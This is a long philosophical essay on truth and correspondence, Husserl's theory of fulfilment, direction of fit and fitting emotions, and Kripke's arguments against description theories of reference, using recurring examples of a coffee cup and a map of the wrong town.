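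Brentano thought Aquinas had come close to the right view by treating the "is" in "God is" as a mere sign of affirmation. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he complained that Aquinas still required every judgement to be a comparison between a representation and its object. *Brentano's Revision of the Correspondence Theory* recounts how Brentano went through the Latin formula word by word to show that it was incoherent.

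Comparing a belief with its object raises a further difficulty. To check her belief against the cup, the woman at her desk has to look, which gives her another mental state about the cup. She is then comparing a belief with a perception, and if she doubts the perception, she needs yet another state to check it. Nobody can step outside all her thinking to see whether it matches the world, which is a strong objection to using likeness as a test of truth. It is a weak objection to the view that truth is a likeness, because a portrait can resemble a sitter whom no living person has seen.

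According to van der Schaar (2023), in *Judgement and Intentionality in Early Brentano*, Brentano said in an 1889 lecture that correspondence gives only a nominal definition of truth, one that doesn't explain what truth is. The definition mentions an existing object, but Brentano thought that people understand what it is for something to exist only by understanding what it is to affirm it correctly. If so, explaining correct affirmation by appeal to the existing object is circular.

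### Judging as someone with evidence would judge

Brentano started instead from judgements that people make with *evidence*, by which he meant self-evidence. He insisted that this was not a feeling of certainty or a compulsion to judge one way. Brandl lists two kinds of self-evident judgement. Some would be obviously contradictory to deny, such as that two is not identical with one. Others are about what is now going on in one's own mind, such as that one is having a certain sensation. Brentano thought that people get the idea of truth by comparing self-evident judgements with ones that are not.

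Most judgements are not self-evident. Brentano called these "blind", but he did not think they were all false. In a manuscript that its editors date to 1914 or later, he wrote that a blind judgement is true if it agrees with a self-evident one in every other respect. The two must have the same object, and they must both accept it or both reject it. On this account, a denial that centaurs exist can be true because it only has to match a self-evident denial, and nothing in the world has to resemble it.

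Usually, though, there is no second judgement to match, because no one is judging with self-evidence that there is coffee in the cup. Brentano therefore appealed to how a person *would* judge if she judged the matter with self-evidence, and critics have charged him with making truth depend on a judge. Brandl considers a question whose answer we don't know. To work out what the self-evident answer would be, we have to answer the question ourselves. "Is it true?" therefore seems to be the more basic question, and defining truth by way of the ideal judge is circular. The only way to avoid the circle is to say that her verdict *makes* the judgement true, but surely she would give that verdict because there is coffee in the cup. This reply also gives up the ordinary conviction, which Tolley (2012) describes in *Idealism and the Question of Truth*, that apart from a few special cases, what is true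 is true whether we like it or not.

The charge is more serious for judgements about cups than for judgements about sensations. Van der Schaar points out that for Brentano only inner perception guarantees that its object exists. A cup is not an object of inner perception, and denying that it contains coffee is not contradictory. So no human could judge with self-evidence that it contains coffee. We would have to imagine a judge with quite different powers, and all we would know about her is that she judges correctly.

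Brandl doubts that Brentano ever meant this as a definition. On the usual account, Brentano gave up correspondence for self-evidence. That account owes a lot to Oskar Kraus, who arranged Brentano's writings on truth in that order when he published them in 1930. Brandl develops a suggestion by Charles Parsons and reads Brentano as a *deflationist*, someone who thinks there is very little to say about what truth is. The judgement that a cup exists is true if and only if a cup exists, the judgement that no centaur exists is true if and only if no centaur exists, and so on. On this reading, self-evidence explains how people acquire the concept of truth, much as seeing red things explains how they acquire the concept of red, but it plays no part in what makes a judgement true.

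A manuscript of March 1915 supports Brandl. Brentano said there that the old adequation formula means only that someone who judges that a thing exists, doesn't exist, is possible or is loved judges truly provided that it does exist, doesn't exist, and so on. The other manuscript is harder to reconcile with Brandl's interpretation, because Brentano wrote there that "true" *originally means* self-evident, which sounds like a definition. Brandl can take "originally" to refer to how people acquire the concept. That reading is slightly strained, but it gives Brentano a much better theory, in which the truth of the belief about the coffee depends only on the coffee.

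Taieb argues that Brentano can consistently reject likeness here while describing reference as a peculiar kind of similarity between a thinker and an existing thing. The similarity belongs to presentations, which are neither true nor false, and Brentano held that there are no negative presentations. Rejecting a centaur therefore doesn't involve a presentation of a "non-centaur", which would need a counterpart in the world. A thought of a centaur resembles nothing that exists and so doesn't refer. That is why someone who has this thought is right if she denies that there are centaurs and wrong if she affirms it.

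For Taieb, a judgement's truth depends on whether the presentation refers. Van der Schaar reverses this order, at least for Brentano's early work. She argues that Brentano can then make sense of a judgement's having an external object only through the idea of correct judgement. On her reading, only correct affirmations and incorrect denials have such objects. Someone who denies that there are tigers is talking about tigers, but only because it would be correct to affirm them. Taieb and van der Schaar would still classify every case in the same way. He relies mostly on texts from 1904 onwards and she on texts from before 1900, so both may be right about the period they study. A drawback of Taieb's order is that it rests on a similarity Brentano never explained.

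### Three features out of four

In Brentano's theory, as in ordinary logic, a judgement is either true or false. Yet some false beliefs are much closer to the truth than others, which may be part of why likeness was attractive. Suppose the woman believes that the cup on her desk is white, is chipped, stands to the left of the lamp and contains coffee. She is right about everything except the coffee. If her belief is that the cup has all four features, it is false, just as it would be if she were wrong about all four.

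*Accuracy*, by contrast, comes in degrees. One simple way to measure it is to give each feature a weight and divide the weight of the features she got right by the total weight. The result depends on the weights:

| Who sets the weights | White | Chipped | Left of the lamp | Contains coffee (wrong) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts all features equally | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
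| Someone who wants a drink | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 3/10 = 0.30 |
| Someone sent to fetch the cup | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9/10 = 0.90 |

None of these people is mistaken. They want different things from the description, and neither the cup nor the belief determines whose weights are right.

Even if we weight all features equally, we still have to decide what counts as one feature. Suppose the cup turns out to contain tea. If "contains coffee" is a single feature, the woman has three right out of four. If we split it into "contains a drink" and "the drink is coffee", she has four right out of five, so her accuracy rises from 0.75 to 0.8 although neither the cup nor her beliefs have changed. She could also get a perfect score by believing only that the cup is white, which would leave out nearly everything about it.

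Whether a belief is true doesn't depend on how much weight anyone gives each feature. The belief that the cup has all four features is false for both the thirsty person and the person fetching the cup. People may have to decide how pale a cup must be to count as white, but once they have, the cup either meets that standard or doesn't.

Neither truth nor accuracy determines which cup she meant. If the next office has an identical cup and lamp, but with coffee in the cup, her description is perfectly accurate of that cup and, with equal weights, only 75 per cent accurate of her own. But she is still thinking about her own cup. We must know which object to check the content against before we can score its accuracy.

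### From an empty thought to the thing itself

A belief can be true or accurate without anybody finding out. In the *Logical Investigations* (1900–01), Husserl was interested in how we find out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Edmund Husserl* gives the example of a person who thinks in the morning that the sunset that day will be beautiful, with few clouds and lots of orange and red. She has not yet experienced the sunset, so her thought is what Husserl called an *empty intention*, where "intention" means any act of having something in mind. If she watches the sky that evening and it looks as she thought it would, the sunset *fulfils* her intention. The content is the same as it was in the morning, but she now has evidence for it.

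Fulfilment differs from belief. A voter may firmly believe that her candidate will win next year's election, even though nothing has yet fulfilled that thought. A straight stick half under water looks bent, but most people who see it don't believe that it is.

Fulfilment can also be partial, and in perception it nearly always is. *Smashing Husserl's Dark Mirror* (Byrne, 2020) uses Husserl's theory to describe someone looking at a gold bar. She sees the front and takes the bar to have a back and an inside, but she means these only emptily. If she turns the bar over, she sees the back and loses sight of the front. In 1901 Husserl arranged all such acts on a scale of *fullness*, from a wholly empty act, in which nothing of the object appears, to an act in which everything meant also appears.

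Husserl did not restrict fulfilment to the senses. One of his examples was the number (5³)⁴. A person can understand this expression without having much idea of the number. She makes the thought clearer by writing the expression out as 5³ × 5³ × 5³ × 5³, then replacing each 5³ with 5 × 5 × 5, and so on down to a sum of ones, which she could call the number itself. She would probably not finish, because the complete sum would have 244,140,625 ones, but Husserl counted every step as a fulfilment, not just the last.

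If the evening is grey instead, the morning's thought is disappointed. According to Huang, in *Presence and Absence in Expression*, Husserl saw such disappointment as a kind of negative fulfilment, which is different from having no fulfilment. If someone falls asleep before sunset, their thought about it is neither fulfilled nor disappointed. An orange sky full of clouds fulfils one part of the morning's thought and disappoints another, much as the cup met three parts of the woman's description and failed the fourth. Only the sunset she was thinking of can disappoint her thought, so a grey sky the following evening would not.

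In 1901, Husserl explained fulfilment as something like filling a container. As Byrne (2020) describes the account in *A “Principally Unacceptable” Theory*, a perception consists of sensations and an interpretation that makes them present an object, while an empty intention has only the interpretation. In fulfilment, the perception gives its fullness to the empty act, which continues underneath. Husserl thought the empty act had to continue because, in his view, only an empty act could give words their meaning. If it stopped when the sunset appeared, the speaker's word "sunset" would lose its meaning.

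### Round squares and dark rooms

Husserl distinguished thoughts by what could fulfil them. In Byrne's example, perception could fulfil the thought that Barack Obama is six feet one inch tall, but only imagination could fulfil the thought that he is twenty feet tall. Nothing could fulfil the thought of a round square, yet Husserl held that "round square" is as genuine a name as any other. It differs from "a round or", which is ungrammatical and meaningless.

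A person discovers that a round square is impossible by trying to picture one. As she tries to unite the roundness and the squareness, each excludes the other. Husserl called this an experience of *conflict*, which is more than a failure to picture anything. The thought of a round square can therefore meet with disappointment but never with fulfilment. This explains how someone can understand the thought well enough to reject it, and it doesn't require the impossible object that Twardowski assigned to the thought.

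Unfortunately, Husserl's 1901 account of empty intentions left no room for such a thought. He realised this in 1913 and 1914, while revising the last of the *Investigations*. Byrne reconstructs the argument from Husserl's example of a room in which the light goes out:

1. A person in the dark is still aware of the furniture around her, and even of which side of it faces her, although she sees nothing.
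2. According to the 1901 account, her awareness must represent the furniture part by part, just as seeing it did, only emptily.
3. Her awareness is then a dark copy of a possible perception, so a matching perception could always fulfil it.
4. If the empty thoughts that sentences express are also copies of possible experiences, then some experience could fulfil any thought, and nobody could think that a square has five angles.

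People can think that a square has five angles, if only to deny it. Husserl held that in "the gold is yellow" the thought represents the connection expressed by "is" as well as the gold and the yellow, and no experience could present such a connection between a square and five angles. A defender of the 1901 account therefore cannot reply that the thought of a square and the thought of five angles are each copies of possible experiences, while the joining of the two is not a copy of anything.

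He therefore gave up the idea that an empty intention represents its object part by part. In the revised account, an empty intention is a modification of an experience, without the experience's sensations or their interpretation. The person still means the object but no longer represents it, so she can combine in thought things that could never appear together.

This also ruled out the container picture, since there was no longer anything to fill. Husserl now said that in fulfilment the experience *replaces* the empty thought. When the sunset appears, seeing it can itself give meaning to the words "the sky is orange", and the morning's thought need not continue underneath. Huang thinks Husserl's earlier argument was always weak. A sentence can mean the same whether or not the speaker sees what she is talking about, but it doesn't follow that the same empty act is present in both cases. An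 empty thought and a perception might each be able to give the sentence that meaning. In the revised account, the morning's thought and the evening's perception are linked because the thing she sees is the thing she meant.

### Does fulfilment make a belief correct?

Fulfilment offers a way to avoid the worry about comparison. A woman who looks into her cup recognises it as the one she had in mind, with coffee in it as she thought. She doesn't have to compare her belief with a cup that nobody has perceived. But the perception that fulfils her belief may be wrong. If a child believes that a straight stick in water is bent, the stick will look the way he thinks it is, and he will still be wrong. Someone who believes there is coffee on the desk and then hallucinates it is in the same position.

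A mental state can also fit its object without being fulfilled. If the woman left coffee in the cup on Friday and the office is locked until Monday, her belief that the coffee is there is true all weekend, though nobody sees it.

Defining fit as complete fulfilment would rule out the child's belief, which on this view has been fulfilled only up to a point, since he will be disappointed when he runs his hand along the stick. But it would also rule out every belief about a cup. A belief would fit only if its object appeared completely as the believer meant it, with nothing left empty, and no one ever sees a cup from all sides at once. By 1913–14 Husserl had even concluded that no experience is completely full, because experience takes time and includes moments that have just passed.

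The definition could require only fulfilment that *would* occur if someone looked in the right way and for long enough, but it would then have the same problem as Brentano's ideal judge. A person who looked properly would see coffee because there is coffee in the cup, and that already makes the belief true. It seems better to say that fulfilment is how people recognise that a belief fits. Disappointment can show them that a denial fits, since people usually find out that there is no coffee by looking for some and seeing an empty cup.

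Fulfilment may still matter to what a belief is. Huang reads the later Husserl as holding that an empty thought has meaning only because it is directed towards fulfilment, even if it can only be disappointed. This is plausible for simple cases. It would be odd to say that a man believes there is coffee in a cup if he had no idea what it would be like to find coffee there, or to find none. Possible experiences would then help to determine what the cup must be like for his belief to be true, but not whether the cup is like that.

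## How belief, desire and emotion are each judged against their objects

A woman can believe that there is coffee in her cup or want there to be, and the content is the same. If the cup is empty, her belief is false, but her desire is only unsatisfied. The result of a mismatch therefore depends on the attitude as well as the content.

### One list, two kinds of mistake

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated this in *Intention* (1957) with a man who goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose the man's list has "butter" on it, but he buys margarine. His mistake is in the shopping, and changing the list to "margarine" would not correct it. If the detective also wrote "butter", the mistake is in the notebook, and changing the word would correct it, even though both lists have the same word and fail to match the same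 purchase. Anscombe added that it makes no difference whether the man wrote his list himself, as a record of what he intended, or his wife gave it to him as an order.

Philosophers now call this a difference in *direction of fit*: a mismatch counts against a belief, but with a desire or an intention it counts against the world. John Searle, the American philosopher who did most to spread the term, used *conditions of satisfaction* for what has to be the case for a belief to be true or a desire to come true. For a belief, these are the same as its correctness condition. The belief that there is coffee in the cup and the desire for there to be some both require coffee in the cup. As Kissine (2007) summarises Searle's view, the "responsibility" for a false belief lies with the person whose mind failed to fit the world, while for an unsatisfied desire it lies with the world, at least from that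 person's point of view. Searle's test was whether changing the state would put things right. The woman can correct a false belief by giving it up, but giving up a desire does not make it come true.

"Responsibility" is a metaphor here, since nobody holds an empty cup responsible for anything. The metaphor also goes further than Anscombe, who wrote about intentions and orders and located the mistake in what the man did. If someone would like sunshine tomorrow and it rains, neither the person nor the weather has made a mistake.

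### What beliefs and desires tend to do

In 1994, Michael Smith tried to replace the metaphor with a *dispositional* account, which describes what each state tends to do. A belief that there is coffee in the cup tends to disappear when the believer has a perception with the content that there is none. A desire for coffee in the cup tends to survive the same perception and to dispose the person to put some there.

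Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, describe people who do not fit this pattern. Fred remains sure that it will not rain even though he sees enormous black clouds and admits that it looks like rain. By Smith's test, his conviction would count as a mere wish for a dry day, which is a desire. Sue supports the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team, but her support disappears whenever they start to lose. By the same test, she would only believe that they will win and not want them to.

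Smith can reply that he was describing a tendency, and that something may stop it from taking effect. Perhaps Fred's belief would have disappeared if he had cared less about his picnic. Sobel and Copp answer with the example of an experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle ahead on a hot road. She has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry, because she knows that the appearance is misleading. Smith could then restrict his account to perceptions that the person accepts as accurate. But accepting a perception of an empty cup as accurate involves believing that the cup is empty, so the account would explain belief in terms of belief.

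This objection succeeds against Smith's attempt to say what beliefs and desires are. It is weaker against his account as a description of how they usually differ, since most people who look into an empty cup stop believing that it contains coffee.

### What ought to change

A *normative* account instead concerns what ought to happen. In a well-known version, which Mark Platts stated but did not endorse, people should change their beliefs to fit the world and, "crudely", change the world to fit their desires. Fred is no longer a problem, because he ought to give up his belief if it is false, whether or not he does.

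Desires now pose the difficulty. A man who idly wishes he had been born in Renaissance Florence has no reason to do anything about it, and someone who would like to kill a stranger out of curiosity certainly shouldn't act on it. Beliefs have no matching exceptions, since a false belief is wrong whatever it is about. A defender can reply that "should" here only describes what it would take to satisfy the desire and is not advice. Sobel and Copp object that the account then says only that beliefs can be true and desires can be satisfied, which is the difference it was meant to explain.

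Nick Zangwill's version relates each state to other states of mind. A state is a belief that there is coffee in the cup only if an experience of coffee there would make the state rational, and a desire for coffee there only if the state alone would make it rational to intend to put some there. The wish about Florence is still a problem, because it could not make any intention rational. Zangwill might deny that it is a desire, but he would then need a separate account of wishes. Sobel and Copp add that "experience" raises the same problem as Smith's "perception", since the driver's experience of a puddle does not make it rational to believe there is one. Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, finds similar faults in Smith's theory and in one by Lloyd Humberstone, but still defends a normative account.

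Humberstone suggested in 1992 that the standard comes from the person's own intentions about her states of mind. Someone who believes that there is coffee in the cup also intends *not to believe it if there is none*. Someone who wants coffee there intends *that there be some, given that she wants it*. This explains whose standard it is. But a man who is giving up smoking may want a cigarette and firmly intend not to have one. Humberstone noticed this difficulty and conceded that "intend" was too strong, but did not find a better word. His theory also explains belief through intention, which already has a direction of fit. And a dog can believe that its dinner is in the bowl, though it has presumably never formed an intention about its beliefs.

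### Can one state have both directions?

Smith thought no state could have both directions of fit, because no state could tend both to disappear and to survive in response to the same perception. He was defending a view that goes back to David Hume, on which a belief never moves anyone to act without a separate desire. In *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, Law describes this view as pretty standard in the philosophy of mind.

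Even so, Smith's definition seems to leave room for a state with both directions of fit. On this definition, a desire survives a contrary perception and moves the person to act, but a state could do the second without the first. A runner's conviction that she will finish the race may keep her going for hours, then vanish when she sees that the organisers have closed the course. A Humean will say that a separate desire to finish kept her going, and it is hard to think of an observation that would show which description is right.

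Ruth Millikan's example of the honeybee's dance is easier for Smith to handle. The dance both indicates where the nectar is and directs other bees to it. If there is no nectar at that place, the dance is wrong, but if a bee flies somewhere else, the mistake is the bee's. But these standards arguably belong to two contents, *there is nectar at that place* and *fly to that place*, each with its own direction of fit.

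### Correct love and correct hate

A desire can be satisfied and still be open to criticism. If a man wants a saucer of mud for its own sake and gets one, the world fits his desire, yet something seems wrong with wanting it. Direction of fit does not capture this, because it concerns whether he gets the mud, not whether mud is worth wanting.

Brentano had an account of how desires and emotions can be correct or incorrect, which Olson, in *Brentano's Metaethics*, finds mainly in an 1889 lecture to the Vienna Law Society. Brentano put desires and emotions in one class and called its basic forms love and hate. Just as a person who judges either accepts or rejects something, a person with an emotion is either for it or against it, and in both cases the two opposed attitudes cannot both be correct. For Brentano, a thing is good if it is correct to love it, bad if it is correct to hate it, and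 better than something else if it is correct to prefer it. Some things, such as the number two, are indifferent, because it is correct neither to love nor to hate them. On this account, the object of someone's love of knowledge is knowledge, not its goodness, and if she goes on to judge that knowledge is good, she is judging that her love is correct.

Brentano thought that a person can tell that her love of knowledge is correct in much the same way as she recognises a self-evident judgement. She compares it with an imagined hatred of knowledge and finds that she experiences only the love as correct. A miser's love of money and a liking for a particular food are blind by comparison. Brentano expected us to call it a matter of taste if another species disliked the food that humans enjoy, but perverse if it loved error for its own sake and hated insight.

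As Olson says, on this theory nobody can explain what correctness is to someone who has not experienced it. This is a serious weakness, because a miser may well report that loving money seems correct to him. Brentano could say that the miser is confusing correctness with strength of feeling, but he offers no way to find out which of them is confused.

In *The Origin of the Knowledge of Right and Wrong* (1903), a review that shares its title with the English translation of Brentano's lecture, the English philosopher G. E. Moore questioned whether "right" could mean the same thing when Brentano applied it to a true belief and to love of something good. If it has two meanings, Brentano failed to say that he was using one name for two qualities. If it has one, Moore thought it could only mean "good in itself", which would commit Brentano to saying that every true belief is good in itself. That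 is hard to accept when the belief is about something trivial.

### The demon and the cruel joke

Philosophers now usually call an emotion *fitting* where Brentano called it "correct". Fear is fitting if its object is dangerous, and admiration is fitting if its object is admirable. Many have followed Brentano in using fittingness to explain value, saying that a person is admirable because it is fitting to admire her. Others appeal to reasons instead, saying that she is admirable because there are reasons to admire her.

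Suppose, however, that a demon will spare only those who admire him. Everyone then has an excellent reason to admire the demon, but he is no more admirable than before. This is the *problem of the wrong kind of reason*. *The Strike of the Demon* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen 2004) discussed it, and versions of the demon have been common in the literature since. Beliefs raise the same problem. If the demon spared only those who believed that the cup was full of coffee, his threat would be a reason to believe it but not evidence that it was true.

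The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* surveys the replies. Some philosophers say the threat is not a reason to admire the demon, only a reason to *want* to admire him or to try to bring it about, perhaps with a hypnotist's help. Many others find this unconvincing, since the threat does seem to count in favour of admiring him. Another proposal is that the right kind of reason concerns the object and the wrong kind concerns the attitude. But the demon is the object here, and it is a fact about him that he will kill people who do not admire him.

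In *Fittingness First*, McHugh and Way avoid the problem by taking fittingness as basic and explaining reasons in terms of it. The threat may be a reason of some sort, but it does not make admiration fitting, so it does not make the demon admirable. Olson points out that Brentano's theory avoids the problem for the same reason, because it starts from correctness. Taking fittingness as basic leaves it unexplained, though, and some philosophers say they have no clear idea of what it is.

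Fittingness is also different from moral goodness. It may be wrong to laugh at a cruel joke, but it does not follow that the joke isn't funny. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson (2000) called this inference the *moralistic fallacy*. Similarly, a widower's grief may harm his children so much that he ought not to feel it, but his wife's death is still a terrible loss. Yao (2023), in *The good fit*, agrees about these cases but thinks that D'Arms and Jacobson find the fallacy in too many places. One of their targets is Gabrielle Taylor's suggestion that anger is never justified because it is wrong to be so concerned with what is due to oneself. Taylor's idea can be more sensible than it sounds, because someone preoccupied with what people owe him may hear an insult in a harmless remark, and his moral fault then explains why his anger doesn't fit.

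Yao holds that calling an emotion fitting endorses it morally as well as for its accuracy. D'Arms and Jacobson's example of a brave warrior counts against this. It may be best for him to feel no fear in a battle his side must not lose, even though the danger is real and fear would fit it.

### Is a fitting emotion like a true belief?

Many philosophers of emotion think that an emotion fits its object when it represents that object accurately. Someone who is afraid of a harmless spider represents it as dangerous, so the fear is unfitting in the way that a false belief is incorrect. On this view, neither a demon's threat nor a moral objection to a joke can make an emotion fitting, because neither can make a representation accurate. But if every emotion represents a value, explaining that value by saying that the emotion fits is circular.

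In *Emotions and Their Correctness Conditions*, Deonna and Teroni (2022) keep the comparison with belief but take danger out of the content of fear. The frightened person has only the spider in mind, and the fear is correct only if the spider is dangerous, because danger is the standard for fear. Someone amused by the same spider could have the same content in mind, but her amusement would have to meet a different standard. Belief seems to work like this too, because someone who believes that there is coffee in the cup need not be thinking about truth.

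In *The fittingness of emotions*, Naar (2021) rejects the comparison with truth and argues that fittingness is a normative relation, closer to being justified than to being true. One of his arguments is that a man who believes a harmless dog is dangerous has made one mistake, and seems to have made another if he is also afraid of it. This argument is not decisive, because the man's fear might just misrepresent the dog a second time, as when a person both believes and seems to see that a straight stick is bent.

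Naar also considers a woman who admires a fraud because of excellent but misleading evidence. Her admiration is appropriate from her point of view but inappropriate in fact. People don't say that a belief is true from one point of view and false in fact, but they do say that a belief is justified and false. "Appropriate" may therefore have two senses for emotions, one corresponding to "true" and the other to "justified" for beliefs.

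Naar's argument from action is better. An offensive remark can make retaliation appropriate as well as anger, and it seems to do so in the same way. Retaliation does not represent anything, so it cannot be appropriate because it is accurate, and it would be odd if anger were appropriate for that reason. Defenders of the comparison with belief have to say that "appropriate" means something different when applied to anger than when applied to retaliation, and nothing in ordinary speech suggests that it does. If Naar is right, a true belief and a fitting fear are correct in different senses, and Moore had good reason to be suspicious of Brentano's use of the word "correct" for both belief and emotion.

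## Why matching an object is not enough to be about it

A belief can be true or false of an object only if something makes it a belief about that object. A simple proposal is that a mental state is about whatever its content fits best. On this view, the woman's belief that a white, chipped cup stands to the left of the lamp is about her cup because her cup is white, chipped and left of the lamp. The identical cup in the next office casts doubt on this, but a defender can reply that a more detailed content would have fit only her own cup.

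### The description theory

A mental picture would rarely single out one object. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on intentionality points out that a picture of a man walking up a hill looks equally like a man walking backwards down it, and that a picture of Mahatma Gandhi resembles all his lookalikes. A description can be more selective, since probably only one Indian nationalist leader was assassinated on 30 January 1948. Frege and Bertrand Russell accordingly held that a name refers to whatever satisfies the description associated with it. Later philosophers, including P. F. Strawson and John Searle, replaced the single description with a cluster, so that a name could still refer even if the speaker was wrong about some of the descriptions.

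Saul Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity*, the text of lectures he gave at Princeton in 1970, stated this theory more exactly than its supporters had, in order to attack it. Slightly simplified, his version is:

1. Each name a speaker uses goes with a cluster of properties, namely those she believes its bearer to have.
2. She believes that one of these properties, or several together, belong to exactly one thing.
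3. If exactly one thing has most of the properties, with the important ones counting for more, the name refers to that thing.
4. If no single thing wins this vote, the name refers to nothing.
5. The speaker knows without investigating that the bearer, if it exists, has most of the properties.
6. It is also a necessary truth that the bearer, if it exists, has most of them.

Kripke added that the properties used to explain a name's reference must not depend on that reference. It would be useless, for example, to say that "Cicero" refers to the man I call "Cicero".

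The vote works like the weighted score for the accuracy of the woman's beliefs about her cup. The description theorist uses the score to find out which cup she meant, but we had to know that before we could work out the score.

The claim about necessity is the easiest to give up. Aristotle taught Alexander the Great, but he would still have been Aristotle if he had gone into another line of work. A description theorist can accept this by saying that the description only *fixes* which man the name refers to, and that the name then stands for him even when we imagine him living differently. Kripke compared this with using a particular stick to fix the length of a metre. Heating the stick might have made it longer, but it would not have changed how long a metre is. The rest of the theory, which is the part that matters for the proposal about best fit, survives this change.

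### Fitting the wrong thing, or two things, or nothing

Most people who have heard of Cicero know only that he was a famous Roman orator, and they don't suppose he was the only one. Someone who can say only that Richard Feynman was "a physicist or something" is still talking about Feynman. Other people have a description that fits only one person but is circular. They know that Einstein discovered the theory of relativity, but if asked what that is, they say it is Einstein's theory.

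Kripke's best-known example concerns speakers with a perfectly good description. Many people know only one thing about the logician Kurt Gödel, which is that he proved arithmetic incomplete. This means roughly that no consistent list of axioms that a computer could generate will yield every truth of arithmetic. Suppose that a man called Schmidt really found the proof, and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. By the weighted vote, these people have been referring to Schmidt when they say "Gödel". Kripke thought it obvious that they refer to Gödel and believe something false about him.

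The handout *Kripke against descriptivism* gives the argument two premises: if the theory were true, we would be referring to Schmidt in this story, and we would in fact be referring to Gödel. The first premise follows from the theory, so the argument depends on the second, which is a judgement about an invented case. Kripke also gave a real case. Many people credit Giuseppe Peano with axioms for the natural numbers that Richard Dedekind discovered first. If the theory were right, someone whose only belief about "Peano" was that he discovered the axioms would be referring to Dedekind, and "Peano discovered the axioms" would be trivially true when she said it, even though it is plainly a mistake about Peano.

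Some philosophers replied to Kripke that a person who says "Gödel used a clever trick at this step of the proof" seems to be talking about whoever wrote the proof. Kripke compared this with seeing Jones in the distance, mistaking him for Smith and saying that Smith is raking the leaves. The speaker is in a sense talking about Jones, but "Smith" is still Smith's name, and she will withdraw the remark when she learns that the man is Jones.

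Keith Donnellan had described a related case in 1966. A guest at a party sees a man holding a martini glass and asks who the man drinking a martini is. The glass contains water, but she has still asked about that man, and would have even if somebody on the balcony were drinking the only martini at the party. Kripke's distinction between what a speaker means and what her words refer to may protect a theory of words from this example, but not the proposal about mental states, because the guest's thought is about the man with the water, whatever her words refer to.

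In other examples, more than one thing fits the same description. In 1975, Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the clear, drinkable liquid in the rivers and taps is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. People there call it "water". Someone on Earth who knows no chemistry would describe water exactly as her counterpart on Twin Earth describes XYZ, yet each is thinking about the liquid on her own planet.

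Strawson had already considered a more extreme case in *Individuals* (1959). For all anyone knows, some distant region of the universe duplicates ours in every detail, including the woman's cup, the lamp beside it, her office, and the history of her planet. Adding detail to the content of her thought would not single out her cup, because every general description that fits it would also fit the duplicate. There is no reason to believe in such a region, but it would be strange if her thought about her own cup depended on there being no copy of it billions of light years away.

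Strawson answered that she can locate everything else by its relation to things she can point out, such as *this* desk. That seems right, but it gives up the idea that fit determines the object. Her duplicate also thinks "this desk" with all the same qualities in mind, yet the two women think of different desks because they are sitting at different desks.

### Descriptions that mention causes

The description theorist's best response is to choose better descriptions, perhaps by taking "Gödel" to mean the man to whom people commonly attribute the proof. Kripke had two objections. First, a speaker may still credit Peano with axioms that most people now attribute to Dedekind. The new kind of description would make her belief about Dedekind, but it is a false belief about Peano. Second, if everyone uses "Gödel" to mean the man to whom everyone attributes the proof, nobody has yet attributed it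 to anyone in particular.

Strawson suggested that one speaker can borrow a reference from another, so that "Gödel" might mean the man whom Joe calls "Gödel". Kripke answered with the example of a speaker who learned the name "Cicero" from Smith, who used it for the Roman orator. The speaker later misremembers and thinks he heard it from Jones, who uses "Cicero" for a German spy. By Strawson's method, the speaker now refers to the spy. It is much more plausible that he still refers to the orator and has merely forgotten where he learned the name.

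A more careful description would be "whoever is at the other end of the causal chain that led to my using this name". The speaker doesn't need to know any of the links. For water, Searle proposed something like "the stuff causing my current experiences of a clear drinkable liquid", which picks out H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. Such descriptions give the right answer about Gödel, Peano and the duplicated region. In a footnote, Kripke credits Robert Nozick with the observation that a suitable description will always be available, since any complete theory of reference states conditions that the referent satisfies, and those conditions can serve as a description.

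A name's referent can satisfy a description without being the referent *because* it satisfies that description. A child who has just heard of Feynman, and has no views about causal chains, can wonder whether he is still alive. If reference required her to have a description of the causal chain in mind, she could not refer to him. If we credit her with that description merely because the chain exists, the chain explains her reference and the description adds nothing. Similarly, an adult who firmly believed that names refer to whatever best fits the speaker's beliefs would still refer to Gödel by "Gödel". Dayley, in *By Gödel I Do Not Mean Schmidt*, similarly argues that Searle's reply to the Gödel case ends up strengthening Kripke's point.

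### No room for complete error

These problems all arise because, if a thought is about whatever its content fits best, nobody can be completely wrong about anything. Suppose that everything a man believes about Gödel is false of Gödel. If his beliefs fit something else better, they are about that thing, and if they fit nothing, they are about nothing. Either way, he has no false beliefs about Gödel. On the weighted-vote version, he cannot even be *mostly* wrong, because his beliefs cannot be about anything that has less than half of the properties by weight.

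People are sometimes that wrong, as in Kripke's example of the prophet Jonah. Biblical scholars can think that Jonah was a real man who was never swallowed by a fish and never preached in Nineveh. A defender might say that some true belief always remains, if only that Jonah was a person with that name. But being a person doesn't distinguish Jonah from anyone else, and a belief about who has the name "Jonah" presupposes that the name already refers to someone.

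### A good map of the wrong town

Robert Cummins's *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996) allows for error by distinguishing a representation's *content*, on which what it fits depends, from its *target*, which is what someone or something is using it to represent on a given occasion. Error is a mismatch between the two, so whatever determines the target must be independent of the content.

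His main example is a chess program that looks ahead through a series of moves. It needs a representation of the position that would result, but it builds one of another position, which happens to be a stalemate, and so rejects a good move. The representation fits the stalemate position perfectly. It is an error only because the program uses it for the position that the moves would produce.

A map works in the same way. Suppose a woman gets off a bus in the town of Ashby to catch a train and takes out a printed map of Barton by mistake. She also has a rough sketch map of Ashby that a friend drew for her.

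| | Church | Station | Bridges | Market square | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barton, and the printed map | north of the river | east of the church | two | beside the church | south of the river |
| Ashby | north of the river | west of the church | one | beside the church | north of the river |
| The friend's sketch | north of the river | west of the church | one | beside the church | south of the river |

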